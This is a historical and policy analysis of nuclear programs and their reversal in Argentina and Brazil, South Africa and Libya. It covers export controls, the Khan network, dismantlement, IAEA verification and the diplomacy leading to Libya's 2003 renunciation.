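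Argentina and Brazil had spent two decades resisting outside inspection together, so they might still have agreed to overlook something. The United States, Canada and Germany would not lift their export controls for ABACC alone, so in December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement. It came into force in March 1994 and put all nuclear material in both countries under international safeguards as well. The export restrictions were more clearly useful here than in 1978, because they gave two governments that wanted trade and technology a reason to accept inspectors from outside the region. Washington also offered supercomputers and satellite technology as an inducement.

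Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then both had accepted the inspections the treaty requires, so joining mostly confirmed their earlier decision.

### How much did they fear each other?

Scholars disagree about what kind of rivalry the agreements ended. Spektor describes two schools of thought. One holds that each country built up its technology as insurance against the other, and that the danger passed when Argentina became too weak to compete. The other holds that the two countries never saw each other as serious nuclear threats and worried more about the United States.

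The Rio witnesses firmly supported the second view. Ornstein said that the news of the Cachimbo shafts "caused some bewilderment" in Argentina but no major concern. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said that relations were good and that his government did not ask for more than the explanation about nuclear waste. But at an earlier workshop in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. The ambassador's 1985 request and the flights over Pilcaniyeu also show more anxiety than the witnesses remembered.

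Recollections like these can establish who approached whom and how officials explained their choices to each other, especially where a cable confirms the story. They are much less reliable on how frightened people were at the time, because the witnesses spoke knowing that nothing terrible had happened. They also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. For example, the witnesses doubted that cooperation would have moved as fast under Neves, whom they remembered as suspicious of Argentina. Yet in February 1985, a month before he was due to take office, Neves promised Alfonsín that he would work toward mutual inspections.

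The witnesses gave a specific reason for their calm that is easier to check. Neither country could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and each knew this about the other. When one country's secret plant became known, the other had years to see what it would be used for. Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted in 1983 if it had thought Pilcaniyeu could produce uranium in quantity. If Brazil would have raced for the bomb, then whatever kept both programs small, including foreign obstruction, helped make the settlement possible.

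But Ricupero's testimony suggests that slowing only Brazil could have postponed the agreement. He recalled that Brazil's nuclear establishment had been very hard to persuade while Argentina was ahead. After Brazil's own success with enrichment in 1987, "it was as if we had tied the game", and freezing the position became easier. On this account, the agreement depended on Brazil catching up, and rough parity between the programs may have mattered as much as their slow pace.

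The first test of prevention is therefore difficult to apply here. The political changes came before either country had a weapon, but without a decision to build one, there is no completion date to compare them with. Obstruction delayed some options, but there is little sign that it stopped a bomb that anyone in authority had ordered.

### Did democracy end the rivalry?

Dunlap mainly argues that cooperation between Argentina and Brazil began among engineers, before both countries moved from military to civilian rule in the 1980s. Both opened their secret plants after that transition, which makes it natural to credit democracy with ending the competition. In June 1974, weeks after India's test, Jorge Cosentino, the director of Atucha I, showed a delegation from Brazil's war college around the reactor. He explained how it worked, said Argentina had no plans to extract its plutonium, and invited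 Brazilian technicians to come and learn whatever they wished. Other visits followed. In January 1977 the two foreign ministries publicly called for systematic exchanges of nuclear technology, and both countries were still under military rule when they reached their 1980 agreement.

Some of this happened under an elected government in Argentina, which lasted until the coup of March 1976. Progress was also uneven. In November 1976 Brazilian officials rejected an Argentine proposal for a joint declaration on nuclear energy, partly because they expected more from West Germany. Still, the generals settled the dam dispute and signed the first nuclear agreement before civilian rule returned, which rules out the strong version of the democratic explanation.

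The generals, though, agreed to help with each other's technology, and both secret enrichment projects began within two years of that agreement. Dunlap attributes the lack of restraints in it to neither side feeling the need for reassurance. That may be true, but then we can't tell from the agreement whether military governments would have accepted limits. The only evidence on that is the 1984 proposal to renounce nuclear explosions, which failed for lack of support while Brazil's generals were still in power.

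Civilian rule alone did not produce inspections. Sarney, who had not been elected by the public and needed the army's goodwill, resisted them throughout his term. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, but the system of mutual inspection came only under Collor, who had won a direct election and was willing to take on the military. He appointed a new head of the nuclear commission, who helped dismantle the parallel program's separate structure. Alfonsín had been freer from the start because defeat in the Falklands had discredited Argentina's armed forces. The difference suggests that the important change was the military's loss of control over nuclear policy, which elections made possible but did not guarantee.

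Lack of money is a rival explanation for the timing. Both nuclear budgets were shrinking, and finance ministries in both countries had come to see the programs as a burden that also scared off investors. Military governments would have faced the same debts, but they might have cut spending without letting in a neighbor's inspectors. Lack of money therefore explains the cuts better than it explains the mutual inspections.

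### What Brazil kept

Both governments dropped their plans for reprocessing plants and reduced their enrichment work, but neither gave up enrichment. Keeping the technology probably made the decision easier, since no Brazilian president had to tell the navy to scrap its centrifuges. This is what one would expect from Mattiacci and Jones's argument about latency.

Brazil's navy is still working toward the submarine it wanted in the 1980s. *Programa nuclear da Marinha lidera investimentos e supera Gripen em 2025* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, describes the navy's nuclear program as Brazil's largest military investment of 2025, with 4.5 times the previous year's funding. *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros* (Correia, 2026) reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited Aramar in August 2026, watched workers assembling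 the submarine's reactor and promised more funds. A month later, the state company NUCLEP finished its share of a trial hull section, which lets engineers test materials and welding before they build the real hull.

The boat is nevertheless thirteen years late. It is now due in 2038, and the navy wants another $194 million a year, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026). France has been helping with the non-nuclear parts since 2008. Since a lack of money can delay a Brazilian nuclear project this much, foreign obstruction may not explain all the delays of the 1980s.

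The submarine will carry conventional weapons, but its fuel raises the same inspection problem as South Korea's planned boats. The navy also wants to keep the design secret. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows Brazil to use safeguarded material for propulsion if it first agrees on special procedures with the IAEA. Brazil opened talks in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022. It says it will make the fuel in plants already under safeguards and that none of the material will go into weapons while the procedures apply.

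The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports four meetings between May 2023 and November 2024, mainly about a land-based prototype reactor. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information, and inspectors tested a procedure for checking the building without seeing what the navy considers secret. The two sides had not reached an arrangement by November, and the agency expected technical talks to continue "for the foreseeable future". Any arrangement must go to the IAEA's board for action. The procedures are meant to cover the prototype as well as the submarine, so Brazil will need them before it fuels the prototype, probably well before 2038. ABACC takes part in the talks and the design checks, which gives Argentina a role in overseeing Brazil's most sensitive remaining nuclear project.

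## Dismantlement records: South Africa

South Africa built nuclear weapons despite foreign obstruction. It finished its first device in November 1979 and had six by November 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk's government stopped production with a seventh partly made. The government then dismantled the weapons and later invited inspectors to check, which produced much of the best evidence. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) contains the inspectors' findings. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) provides many technical details. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee on the team with clearance to examine the designs.

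### What outside pressure did

South Africa mined its own uranium, so no supplier could cut off the raw material. By 1969 its scientists had a laboratory version of their own enrichment method, in which uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen spin through small fixed tubes and the heavier molecules drift outward. They built a pilot plant, the Y Plant, next to the Pelindaba research center near Pretoria. It was fully running by March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

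The United States had supplied South Africa with a research reactor, SAFARI-1, and about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade fuel for it. It stopped supplying fuel in the mid-1970s and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. After the 1978 nonproliferation law, it also refused to release uranium that South Africa was having enriched for its Koeberg power station. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and had chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, argued that these measures probably pushed the country toward full proliferation and removed the little leverage Washington had (Stumpf 1995).

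Stumpf's argument depends on when the work, which began as a study of explosives for mining, became a weapons program. Stumpf gives 1977, after the fuel cut-off. Barletta and Ellington (1999) list the conflicting dates in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. De Klerk, IAEA officials and J. W. de Villiers, who is widely believed to have led the explosives work in the 1970s, gave 1974, and an American intelligence report gave 1973. If the change came in 1973 or 1974, the fuel dispute came too late to have caused it, though it may have made the government more determined.

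Embargoes on equipment made the work harder. According to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*, South Africa had to find secret sources in neighboring countries for tungsten, a controlled metal it used around the bomb's core, and its engineers adapted simple machine tools to cut complex shapes. When they could not buy seals for the Y Plant's compressors, they developed their own. Most of the equipment they imported was not on the nuclear export lists. We can't tell from the inspectors' findings how long the embargoes delayed the program, because the government let the IAEA in on condition that it did not ask about foreign suppliers.

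South Africa's longest recorded delays arose within its own program. In August 1979 a runaway chemical reaction shut the Y Plant, which produced no more highly enriched uranium for almost two years. Armscor, the state arms company that took over the weapons work that year, completed a prototype that an aircraft could carry in 1982, but did not finish a fully approved model until August 1987. The IAEA attributes most of the time between the two to rigorous safety and security testing. Kelley writes that a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect and that the armed forces had no usable weapon until 1988.

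The fuel cut-off may have slowed the arsenal's growth a little, because the Y Plant also had to make reactor fuel. Less than half of the plant's highly enriched uranium went to the weapons program. But Kelley notes that Armscor was slow to build weapons even as its supply of uranium grew, so it probably would not have built bombs much sooner with more uranium.

### The exposed test site

A Soviet satellite found South Africa's test site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari, in the summer of 1977, and the Soviet government told the United States. Engineers had dug two shafts, the deeper one 385 meters. They planned a rehearsal that August with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot explode, and a real test the following year. France, which had contracted to supply the Koeberg reactors, warned of "grave consequences" for relations. South Africa abandoned the site in August 1977.

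Foreign pressure stopped South Africa's test but didn't delay its first bomb, because the uranium for it wasn't ready yet. In 1978 South African engineers built a smaller device that they could take to a test site quickly, and they loaded it with uranium in November 1979. They had also chosen a gun-type design, the kind that the United States dropped on Hiroshima without testing it first. Preventing a test hinders a state much less if it can trust its weapon without one.

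A test may have taken place anyway. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion. The CIA reported that it was probably a test involving Israel and South Africa, but a panel of scientists appointed by President Carter thought the signal was probably not nuclear. Stumpf answered that no South African device contained highly enriched uranium until two months later. That date makes a South African bomb unlikely but does not rule out South African help with an Israeli one, which Stumpf also denied.

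The exposure embarrassed the government, so it hid the program better. It took the weapons work away from the civilian scientists, who had failed to hide the shafts from satellites. Armscor built a new factory, called Circle, inside a vehicle testing ground, down a turn-off marked only "Workshop". David Albright, who described the site in a 1994 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that it was essentially invisible to foreign intelligence. Washington had caught Taiwan repeatedly, but outsiders made only one important discovery in South Africa, before the country had a bomb, and then lost track of the program.

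### The devices and the three-stage strategy

Each deliverable device weighed about a metric ton, was 1.8 meters long and contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Armscor estimated the explosive yield at 10 to 18 kilotons, similar to the Hiroshima bomb. A modified Buccaneer bomber could carry one. Staff stored the two halves of each device separately, and joining them required codes held by four people, including the head of government.

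In 1978 the government adopted a three-stage strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States, and perhaps other Western governments, that it had them. If those governments did not step in, it would announce the weapons publicly or explode one underground. The strategy was meant to pressure Western governments, which might prefer rescuing a government they disliked to seeing a nuclear war in Africa. South Africa never went beyond the first stage.

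South Africa did prepare for the last stage of its strategy. In 1988, with up to 50,000 Cuban troops in Angola, Armscor built a metal shed over one of the Kalahari test shafts, pumped out the water and trucked it away so that wet ground would not reveal the work. Some officials told Albright that foreign intelligence agencies spotted the shed anyway, and that the West then pressed Moscow and Havana to leave Angola. If so, the strategy worked before the government had formally used it, but the officials offered no evidence beyond their belief.

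Officials insisted they had never meant to use the weapons in war. Roger Jardine, who coordinated science policy for the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, did not believe them. Many ANC members thought the white government would have bombed black Africans to preserve its rule. Kelley found evidence for both views. The armed forces never specified what yield they needed, which suggests nobody had planned how to fight with the bombs. But senior people at Armscor wanted to develop 100-kiloton weapons, which would have been aimed largely at cities.

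### Why the government gave them up

President P. W. Botha had already capped the program at seven gun-type devices in September 1985 and stopped the work on plutonium. An official told Albright that he did so because the cost could have risen sharply. Kelley treats this as a decision to end the program once the seven were complete, and Stumpf calls it possibly the first sign of the later turnaround. But Armscor built a second complex, Advena, for more advanced designs, and planned to replace all seven devices with improved ones by 2000.

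Stumpf's main explanation for the reversal is that the military threat disappeared. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that Cuban troops would withdraw, and Namibia, which South Africa had ruled for decades, began moving to independence. The weapons had lost their strategic purpose. But Botha remained president for nearly eight months after the agreement, and production continued.

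The end of the Cold War is harder to separate from that settlement. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993), by de Villiers, Jardine and the American scholar Mitchell Reiss, includes the collapse of the Soviet Union among the causes. Martha van Wyk, a historian of the American arms embargo, also links the decision to the Soviet collapse and to Moscow's withdrawal of support from the region. The collapse came too late to explain the decision, since the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991 and de Klerk ordered a study of dismantlement shortly after taking office in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. The Soviet retreat from southern Africa fits the dates better, and it probably affected Pretoria mainly by helping to end the war in Angola.

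De Klerk's wish to end South Africa's isolation best explains the timing. According to a newspaper account cited by Barletta and Ellington, he told his senior advisers that September that both apartheid and the nuclear program had to end for the country to rejoin the international community. Officials had discussed joining the NPT throughout the 1980s but, Stumpf writes, saw no benefit in it without political reform at home. Once reform was coming, membership offered better relations with the rest of Africa and a way back into nuclear trade. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* also lists isolation as a reason, along with the end of the fighting in Namibia and the move toward majority rule.

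With majority rule approaching, white leaders may also have wanted to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to an ANC government. Neither Stumpf nor the Foreign Affairs article gives this as a reason, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. De Klerk signed the dismantlement order 15 days after releasing Nelson Mandela from prison, and his government destroyed the program's documents a year before the first democratic election. In Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, civilian governments took over secret programs and opened them. In 1992 and 1993, foreign newspapers reported that the ANC might sell bomb uranium to Cuba or the Palestine Liberation Organization. The ANC called these stories mischief by Pretoria's intelligence services.

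Fear of the ANC may well have strengthened the case for disarming and for doing it quickly, but the surviving evidence does not show that it was the deciding reason. De Klerk approved the dismantling in November 1989, when the ANC was still illegal and no election was expected soon. He also left the uranium in the country, where the next government would inherit it.

The armed forces did not object. Kelley thinks they saw a handful of bombs as an expensive liability in a war fought across open country, as Koch's theory would predict. Foreign pressure also deserves some credit, apart from any delay it caused. Sanctions made isolation costly, and by 1989 the bomb was one of the things keeping the country isolated.

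### Making the decision hard to undo

De Klerk put the order to dismantle the weapons in writing on 26 February 1990, after the Y Plant had closed. Officials considered removing half of every device first, which would have disarmed the country quickly. De Klerk chose to dismantle one device at a time, so that South Africa kept some deterrent until the last one was dismantled. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist whom he appointed to audit the process, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the idea of disarming.

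Dismantlement began in July 1990. Technicians at Circle removed the uranium cores, melted them and cast them into ingots, which drivers took to Pelindaba at night. The first convoys had military guards, but Armscor withdrew them when local residents began asking questions. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, before the last of the uranium had left Circle. The final shipment arrived in the early hours of 6 September, ten days before the agreement that put the material under IAEA safeguards. Workers then tore out walls and dug up the concrete floor at Circle so that officials could plausibly deny that anyone had processed uranium there.

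Stumpf says the dismantling was essentially complete by June 1991, but that was true mainly of the uranium. According to Kelley, the weapons stayed at Circle, intact except for their cores, until 1993 in case the government changed its mind. Albright reports that the destruction of major components began earlier, in 1992. Either way, South Africa joined the treaty with most of its bomb hardware still in storage. To use it, the government would have had to take uranium that inspectors were by then counting, so safeguards did more to prevent a restart than scrapping parts did.

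The government kept all this secret at first. The NPT did not require members to confess to past programs, and officials feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. But inspectors grew suspicious when South Africa declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. In 1992, acting on a tip, they visited Vastrap and saw the metal shed. Their hosts told them the air force used it as a store and workshop, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. No test had taken place, but the inspectors had not learned what the shed was for.

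Leaks and pressure from the ANC made the bombs harder to keep secret. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the remaining documents on 17 March 1993. Staff finished on the 23rd, and the next day he told parliament about the bombs. He then invited the IAEA to inspect anything connected with them.

### How inspectors reconstructed past production

A decade before inspectors went into Libya, inspectors in South Africa needed to know whether the country had made more bomb material than it declared. Its enrichment plant had run for some fifteen years without outside monitoring. The basic check is to account for all the uranium-235 that entered the plant, which has to end up in the enriched product, the leftover depleted uranium, or known losses. If the declared amounts do not add up to what went in, some product may be hidden.

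The first uranium-235 balance, in 1992, did not add up because of the plant's waste. Most of the uranium-235 was in more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which the plant's managers considered nearly worthless and had never measured precisely. A small error in estimating the cylinders' contents could therefore look like a large amount of missing bomb material.

So the team also calculated what the plant could have produced. It checked thousands of operating records to see which parts of the plant ran on which days, when they broke down, how much gas the chemical reactions consumed and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant used. Operators normally have to keep such records for only five years, but many from the mid-1970s had survived. By September 1993 most of the discrepancy was gone, and the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much highly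 enriched uranium as South Africa had declared.

Auditors also matched Armscor's records of uranium received and returned against the Atomic Energy Corporation's. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that the weapons program received 478 kilograms. Staff recycled about 88 kilograms as scrap and lost about 6, which left 385 kilograms in seven cores. Inspectors compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books of each weapon's construction. At an army range near Potchefstroom, they found a metal fragment with unexpected traces of highly enriched uranium. The South Africans explained that the fragment came from parts they had machined on the same lathes as the bomb cores, and Kelley considered the question settled.

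South Africa's records didn't show how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, or how the 1979 demonstration device was taken apart. An independent estimate by the American physicist Thomas Cochran put total production at the equivalent of 735 kilograms of 90-percent enriched uranium, give or take 53. The institute's later figure, 990 kilograms at an average of 68 percent, contains about as much uranium-235 as 748 kilograms at 90 percent, so the two agree well. But Cochran's margin of error is about as much enriched uranium as one South African bomb contained. No outsider could have confirmed de Klerk's 2012 claim, quoted by Connecticut Public (2017), that his country could account for "every milli-milli-milligram".

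Confidence in the result rests partly on later IAEA findings. The agency sent a special mission back to the main sites in 2004 and found no sign of renewed work. In 2010 it concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. By then the agency had lost most of its own evidence from 1993. Kelley reports that a clerk destroyed some of the last surviving files in 2009.

### The uranium and skills that remained

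South Africa kept its bomb material. The Atomic Energy Corporation wanted the uranium for the SAFARI-1 reactor, which makes medical isotopes. It estimated in 1993 that this use would earn 400 to 500 million rand over ten years, compared with 15 million from selling the uranium. The ANC opposed any sale before the election. Since then the reactor has used part of the stock, and South Africa has diluted some of the rest to low enrichment. The institute estimates that at the end of 2014 the country still had 700 to 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, much of it already used in the reactor. Of this, 220 to 250 kilograms was unused and enriched to 80 or 90 percent, enough for four bombs of the old design.

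Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reports that Gwede Mantashe, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2024 that the country still had a stockpile. According to a parliamentary reply published by the monitoring site People's Assembly, South Africa has neither diluted the remaining uranium nor sent it to the United States. The IAEA monitors it through a round-the-clock link to Vienna and sends inspectors, sometimes unannounced. A future government could not use the uranium without being noticed quickly, but it would not have to produce the material, which is usually the slowest step in building a weapon.

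Some of the expertise went elsewhere. In 1993 Kelley's team found Circle making magnets of the right size and strength for enrichment centrifuges. Kelley suspects that this work, and engineers looking for new jobs, may have helped the smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. If so, South Africa's giving up its program made another country's program slightly easier.

### Reversal after completion

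Under the first test of prevention, South Africa's disarmament can't be credited to delay, because the change of leader came ten years after the first device. Yet South Africa gave up the program and has not resumed it for more than three decades, so prevention is sometimes still possible after a state has built a weapon. Delaying the first device until 1990 would probably not have changed that outcome, but it would have kept nuclear weapons from a government that was fighting a war in Angola.

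South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, so it is weak evidence that others would do the same. Several conditions made the decision unusually easy. The arsenal was small, the armed forces had no real use for it, and the enemy it was meant to deter was leaving the region. Because the weapons were secret, de Klerk did not have to win over voters who were proud of them, and he told the public only after the weapons had been destroyed. A leader whose country has tested its bombs openly and trained its forces to use them would have to make the same decision in public, against opposition from people with a stake in keeping them.

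## Inspection records and interviews: Libya

South Africa built six bombs with its own uranium and engineers, while Libya, which had oil money and foreign sellers, never enriched any uranium in 33 years. Muammar Gaddafi seized power in September 1969, began looking for a bomb the next year and gave up in December 2003. Afterward, inspectors examined the equipment, and the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed officials in Tripoli while Gaddafi was still in power. Their findings help separate the delay foreigners imposed from the delay Libya caused itself.

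### What foreign governments withheld

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished weapon. His deputy asked China in 1970, and Libyan representatives later asked Pakistan and India, but none agreed. Libya found it nearly as hard to buy the equipment to make one. In 1973 the French government stopped a company from selling it 20 calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets, according to *Libya Nuclear Overview*, a profile by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States, France and China all declined to supply reactors later in the decade. The Soviet Union sold Libya a small research reactor for a site at Tajoura, near Tripoli, but made it ratify the NPT as a condition.

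*They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British pressure on Libya, describes more refusals in the 1980s. The United States got Argentina to drop a sale of shielded rooms for extracting plutonium, and ended Libya's talks with a Belgian firm about a plant to process uranium. In 1986 the Soviet Union canceled plans to sell Libya a power reactor, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev suspected what Libya wanted it for.

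Sanctions imposed for another reason caused the clearest interruption to Libya's program. In 1991 Libya agreed to buy centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network, which was selling Pakistan's enrichment designs abroad. The next year the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya because it would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner. The IAEA's 2008 overview of the program, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, reports that much of Khan's equipment stayed in storage in Dubai and that Libya received no complete centrifuges until 1997. Iranian scientists told the agency that they had seen the stored equipment and received some of it, so the embargo on Libya left goods available for Iran to buy.

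Not all of those five years were due to the embargo. Libyan officials told the IAEA that Khan's information had not been worth what they paid, and *They Will Laugh at Us* says that Libya fell out with the network because the centrifuges were outdated.

### What Libya did to itself

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, attributes Libya's failure mainly to the way Gaddafi governed. In the 1970s he dismantled most of the state's institutions to concentrate power in his own hands, which left nobody able to plan a complicated technical project or check on its progress. Scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not fire them because it had so few. Some of the Egyptians it hired to fill the gaps went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya. Phones and photocopiers did not work. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging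 because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet reactor.

Libya's nuclear program moved slowly even when suppliers were willing to help. Khan first offered his centrifuges in January 1984, and Libyan officials told the IAEA that they turned him down because the country lacked the people to use them. (According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libya made the request and Khan declined it, for the same reason.) A Japanese company delivered a uranium conversion plant in 1986 without assembly instructions, and it stayed unassembled until 1998. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya for about a decade and left without producing one that ran. Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, but Libya did not successfully test one until October 2000.

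So the embargo delayed Libya by five years at most, while its own weakness held the program back throughout. But each problem made the other worse. When Argentina lost its supply of American fuel, it built an enrichment plant, whereas Libya could only look for another seller, so each refusal set it back further. The United States also added a little to the staff shortage by barring Libyans from studying nuclear science there in the 1980s, though the Libyan regime had shown little interest in training them anyway. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich 2013) cites Egyptian experts at Tajoura who recalled having to persuade the regime to send students abroad at all.

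Gaddafi's commitment is harder to judge. At a seminar summarized by VCDNP (2017), a research center in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the program was never his top priority. Yet he spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. His spending suggests that he wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one, but was not willing to rebuild the state to get it.

### What inspectors found

Khan sold Libya two models of centrifuge, which the IAEA calls the L-1 and the more advanced L-2. The IAEA's findings suggest that the program was less formidable than Libya's purchases made it seem. American officials had at first called it "robust".

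| Item | What Libya received | Condition when the program ended |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more | Three small cascades begun, none complete |
| L-2 centrifuges | Two machines, then large shipments of parts from an order for 10,000 | No rotors, so no complete machines from the order |
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | Never used in a centrifuge |
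| Conversion plant | Modular equipment, in 1986 | Partly assembled, never operated |
| Weapon design | Documents, in 2001 or 2002 | No sign of any work based on them |

Sources disagree slightly about how many centrifuges worked. The IAEA reports that Libya had not finished assembling any of its cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines when it moved the equipment elsewhere for security in April 2002. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the cascade of nine was operational. Nine machines would still have been less than a thousandth of the plant Libya had ordered.

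The L-2 shipments lacked rotors, the parts that spin. Libya probably meant to make them itself, because the teams that later cleared out the program removed machines for shaping high-strength steel and 38 tons of a type suitable for rotors. Making rotors requires precision, and Libya's engineers had failed at simpler tasks.

Libya also had no plant that could turn uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of concentrate from Niger, enough for many bombs. It asked Khan's network about buying 20 tonnes of the gas and received 2 tonnes. If that was natural uranium, it contained about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what a first bomb needs.

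Inspectors visited military workshops and missile institutes and concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture the parts of a weapon. They were more worried about the network's other customers. Much of its information, including some on weapon design, existed as computer files that were easy to copy.

The IAEA called Libya's account of the later Khan purchases "consistent" with its findings, because payment records, shipping papers and interviews supported it. It was less confident about the 1980s, from which few documents survived, and said only that Libya's account was "not inconsistent", meaning that nothing contradicted it.

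In late 2003, inspectors thought Libya was three or four years from starting up its enrichment plant, and it would then have had to enrich the uranium and build a weapon. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the program's head, Matuq Muhammad Matuq, both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she calls that estimate clearly unrealistic. Khan's network might have supplied some of what Libya lacked, since it was reportedly preparing to help with weapon design as well, but Libya would still have needed people to run the plant.

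The IAEA had not discovered any of this itself, although Libya had been under safeguards since 1980. Between 1984 and 1990, Libyan scientists irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the safeguarded Tajoura reactor and extracted a little plutonium without reporting it. Inspectors were checking the material that Libya declared, while the centrifuge work went on elsewhere. Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, count ten nuclear sites that Libya had not disclosed before its announcement. Even the cooperative inspections that followed missed several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which Gaddafi had kept back and the new government found after he fell.

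### From Lockerbie to the December announcement

The 2003 agreement grew out of a dispute about terrorism. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board, 189 of them American. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991, and the UN sanctions followed. In 1992 Libya signaled that it would discuss its weapons programs, but Washington refused to negotiate about anything else until it had settled Lockerbie. The victims' families had great influence in Congress. American policy since 1986 had also been to get rid of Gaddafi, so he had little reason to disarm.

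In August 1998 the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie case from the weapons programs. They offered to lift the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the suspects for trial in the Netherlands, but American sanctions over the weapons programs stayed in place. Libya handed the men over in April 1999, and secret talks with both governments began the next month. The United States had stopped demanding regime change. Libya still kept buying nuclear equipment, and it placed its huge order with Khan during these years.

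The talks turned to weapons of mass destruction in March 2003, when Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air". *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) uses interviews with nine former officials to reconstruct what followed. A British officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the invasion of Iraq began. President Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the matter to their intelligence services and kept it from nearly everyone else, including most of Bush's cabinet. Stephen Kappes of the CIA met the Libyans in April, May and August but made no progress on inspections. In September Gaddafi received him in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986, and angrily denied having such weapons.

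On 3 October 2003 the German-owned ship BBC China, bound for Libya, stopped at the Italian port of Taranto at the request of Western governments. Officials removed five containers labeled "used machine parts", which held centrifuge parts from Khan's network. The CIA had informants in the network and knew what to look for. Some American officials wanted to announce the seizure, but Bush and Blair kept it secret, and four days later a British officer told the Libyans about it privately. The Libyans agreed to let in a team of experts, who arrived on 19 October.

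The Libyans still said little about the nuclear program. On 20 November Kappes gave Musa Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the centrifuge purchase. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had sought nuclear weapons and showed their visitors the bomb design. Negotiators met in London on 16 December to agree on a public statement. Gaddafi hesitated until Blair telephoned to promise a positive response. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. An American transport aircraft flew the uranium gas and the most sensitive centrifuge parts out of Libya in January 2004, and a ship took most of the rest in March.

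### Fear, money or failure?

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the war in Iraq. Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came only days after American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein. Indyk (2004), an American diplomat who had taken part in the earlier talks, rejected the claim in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand*. The dates support him on the capture. Soldiers found Saddam on 13 December, the day after the second team had finished its visit, and the news made Gaddafi less willing to go ahead. Libya had also offered to discuss its weapons a decade before the invasion of Iraq.

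Fear is harder to dismiss as a motive for Libya's approach in March 2003, when an invasion of Iraq was plainly coming. By the foreign minister's account, Bush had already sent word in 2001 that Gaddafi must give up his weapons or see them destroyed. But earlier threats had the opposite effect. After the American air raid of 1986, Gaddafi said that Arabs needed a nuclear bomb to defend themselves, and the program grew after September 2001. *They Will Laugh at Us* explains this by arguing that a threatened government will give in only if it believes that compliance will bring safety. Gaddafi feared that an admission would give Washington an excuse for war. According to Saif al-Islam, the quiet handling of the BBC China convinced his father that the Americans were not planning to use it that way. Saif al-Islam is not a neutral source, since he had favored his father's decision, but his account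 fits the sequence of events, because Libya admitted more each time the Americans privately showed that they already knew.

Economic need was real and lasted longer. Inflation reached 50 percent in 1994, unemployment was 25 percent in 2003, and Libya was pumping half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s because sanctions had deprived the industry of investment. Need explains why Libya kept returning to the negotiations, and why officials who wanted to open the economy gained influence over the hardliners. But it does not explain why Libya gave up the program when it did, since the country had been short of money for well over a decade and made its largest nuclear purchase during that time.

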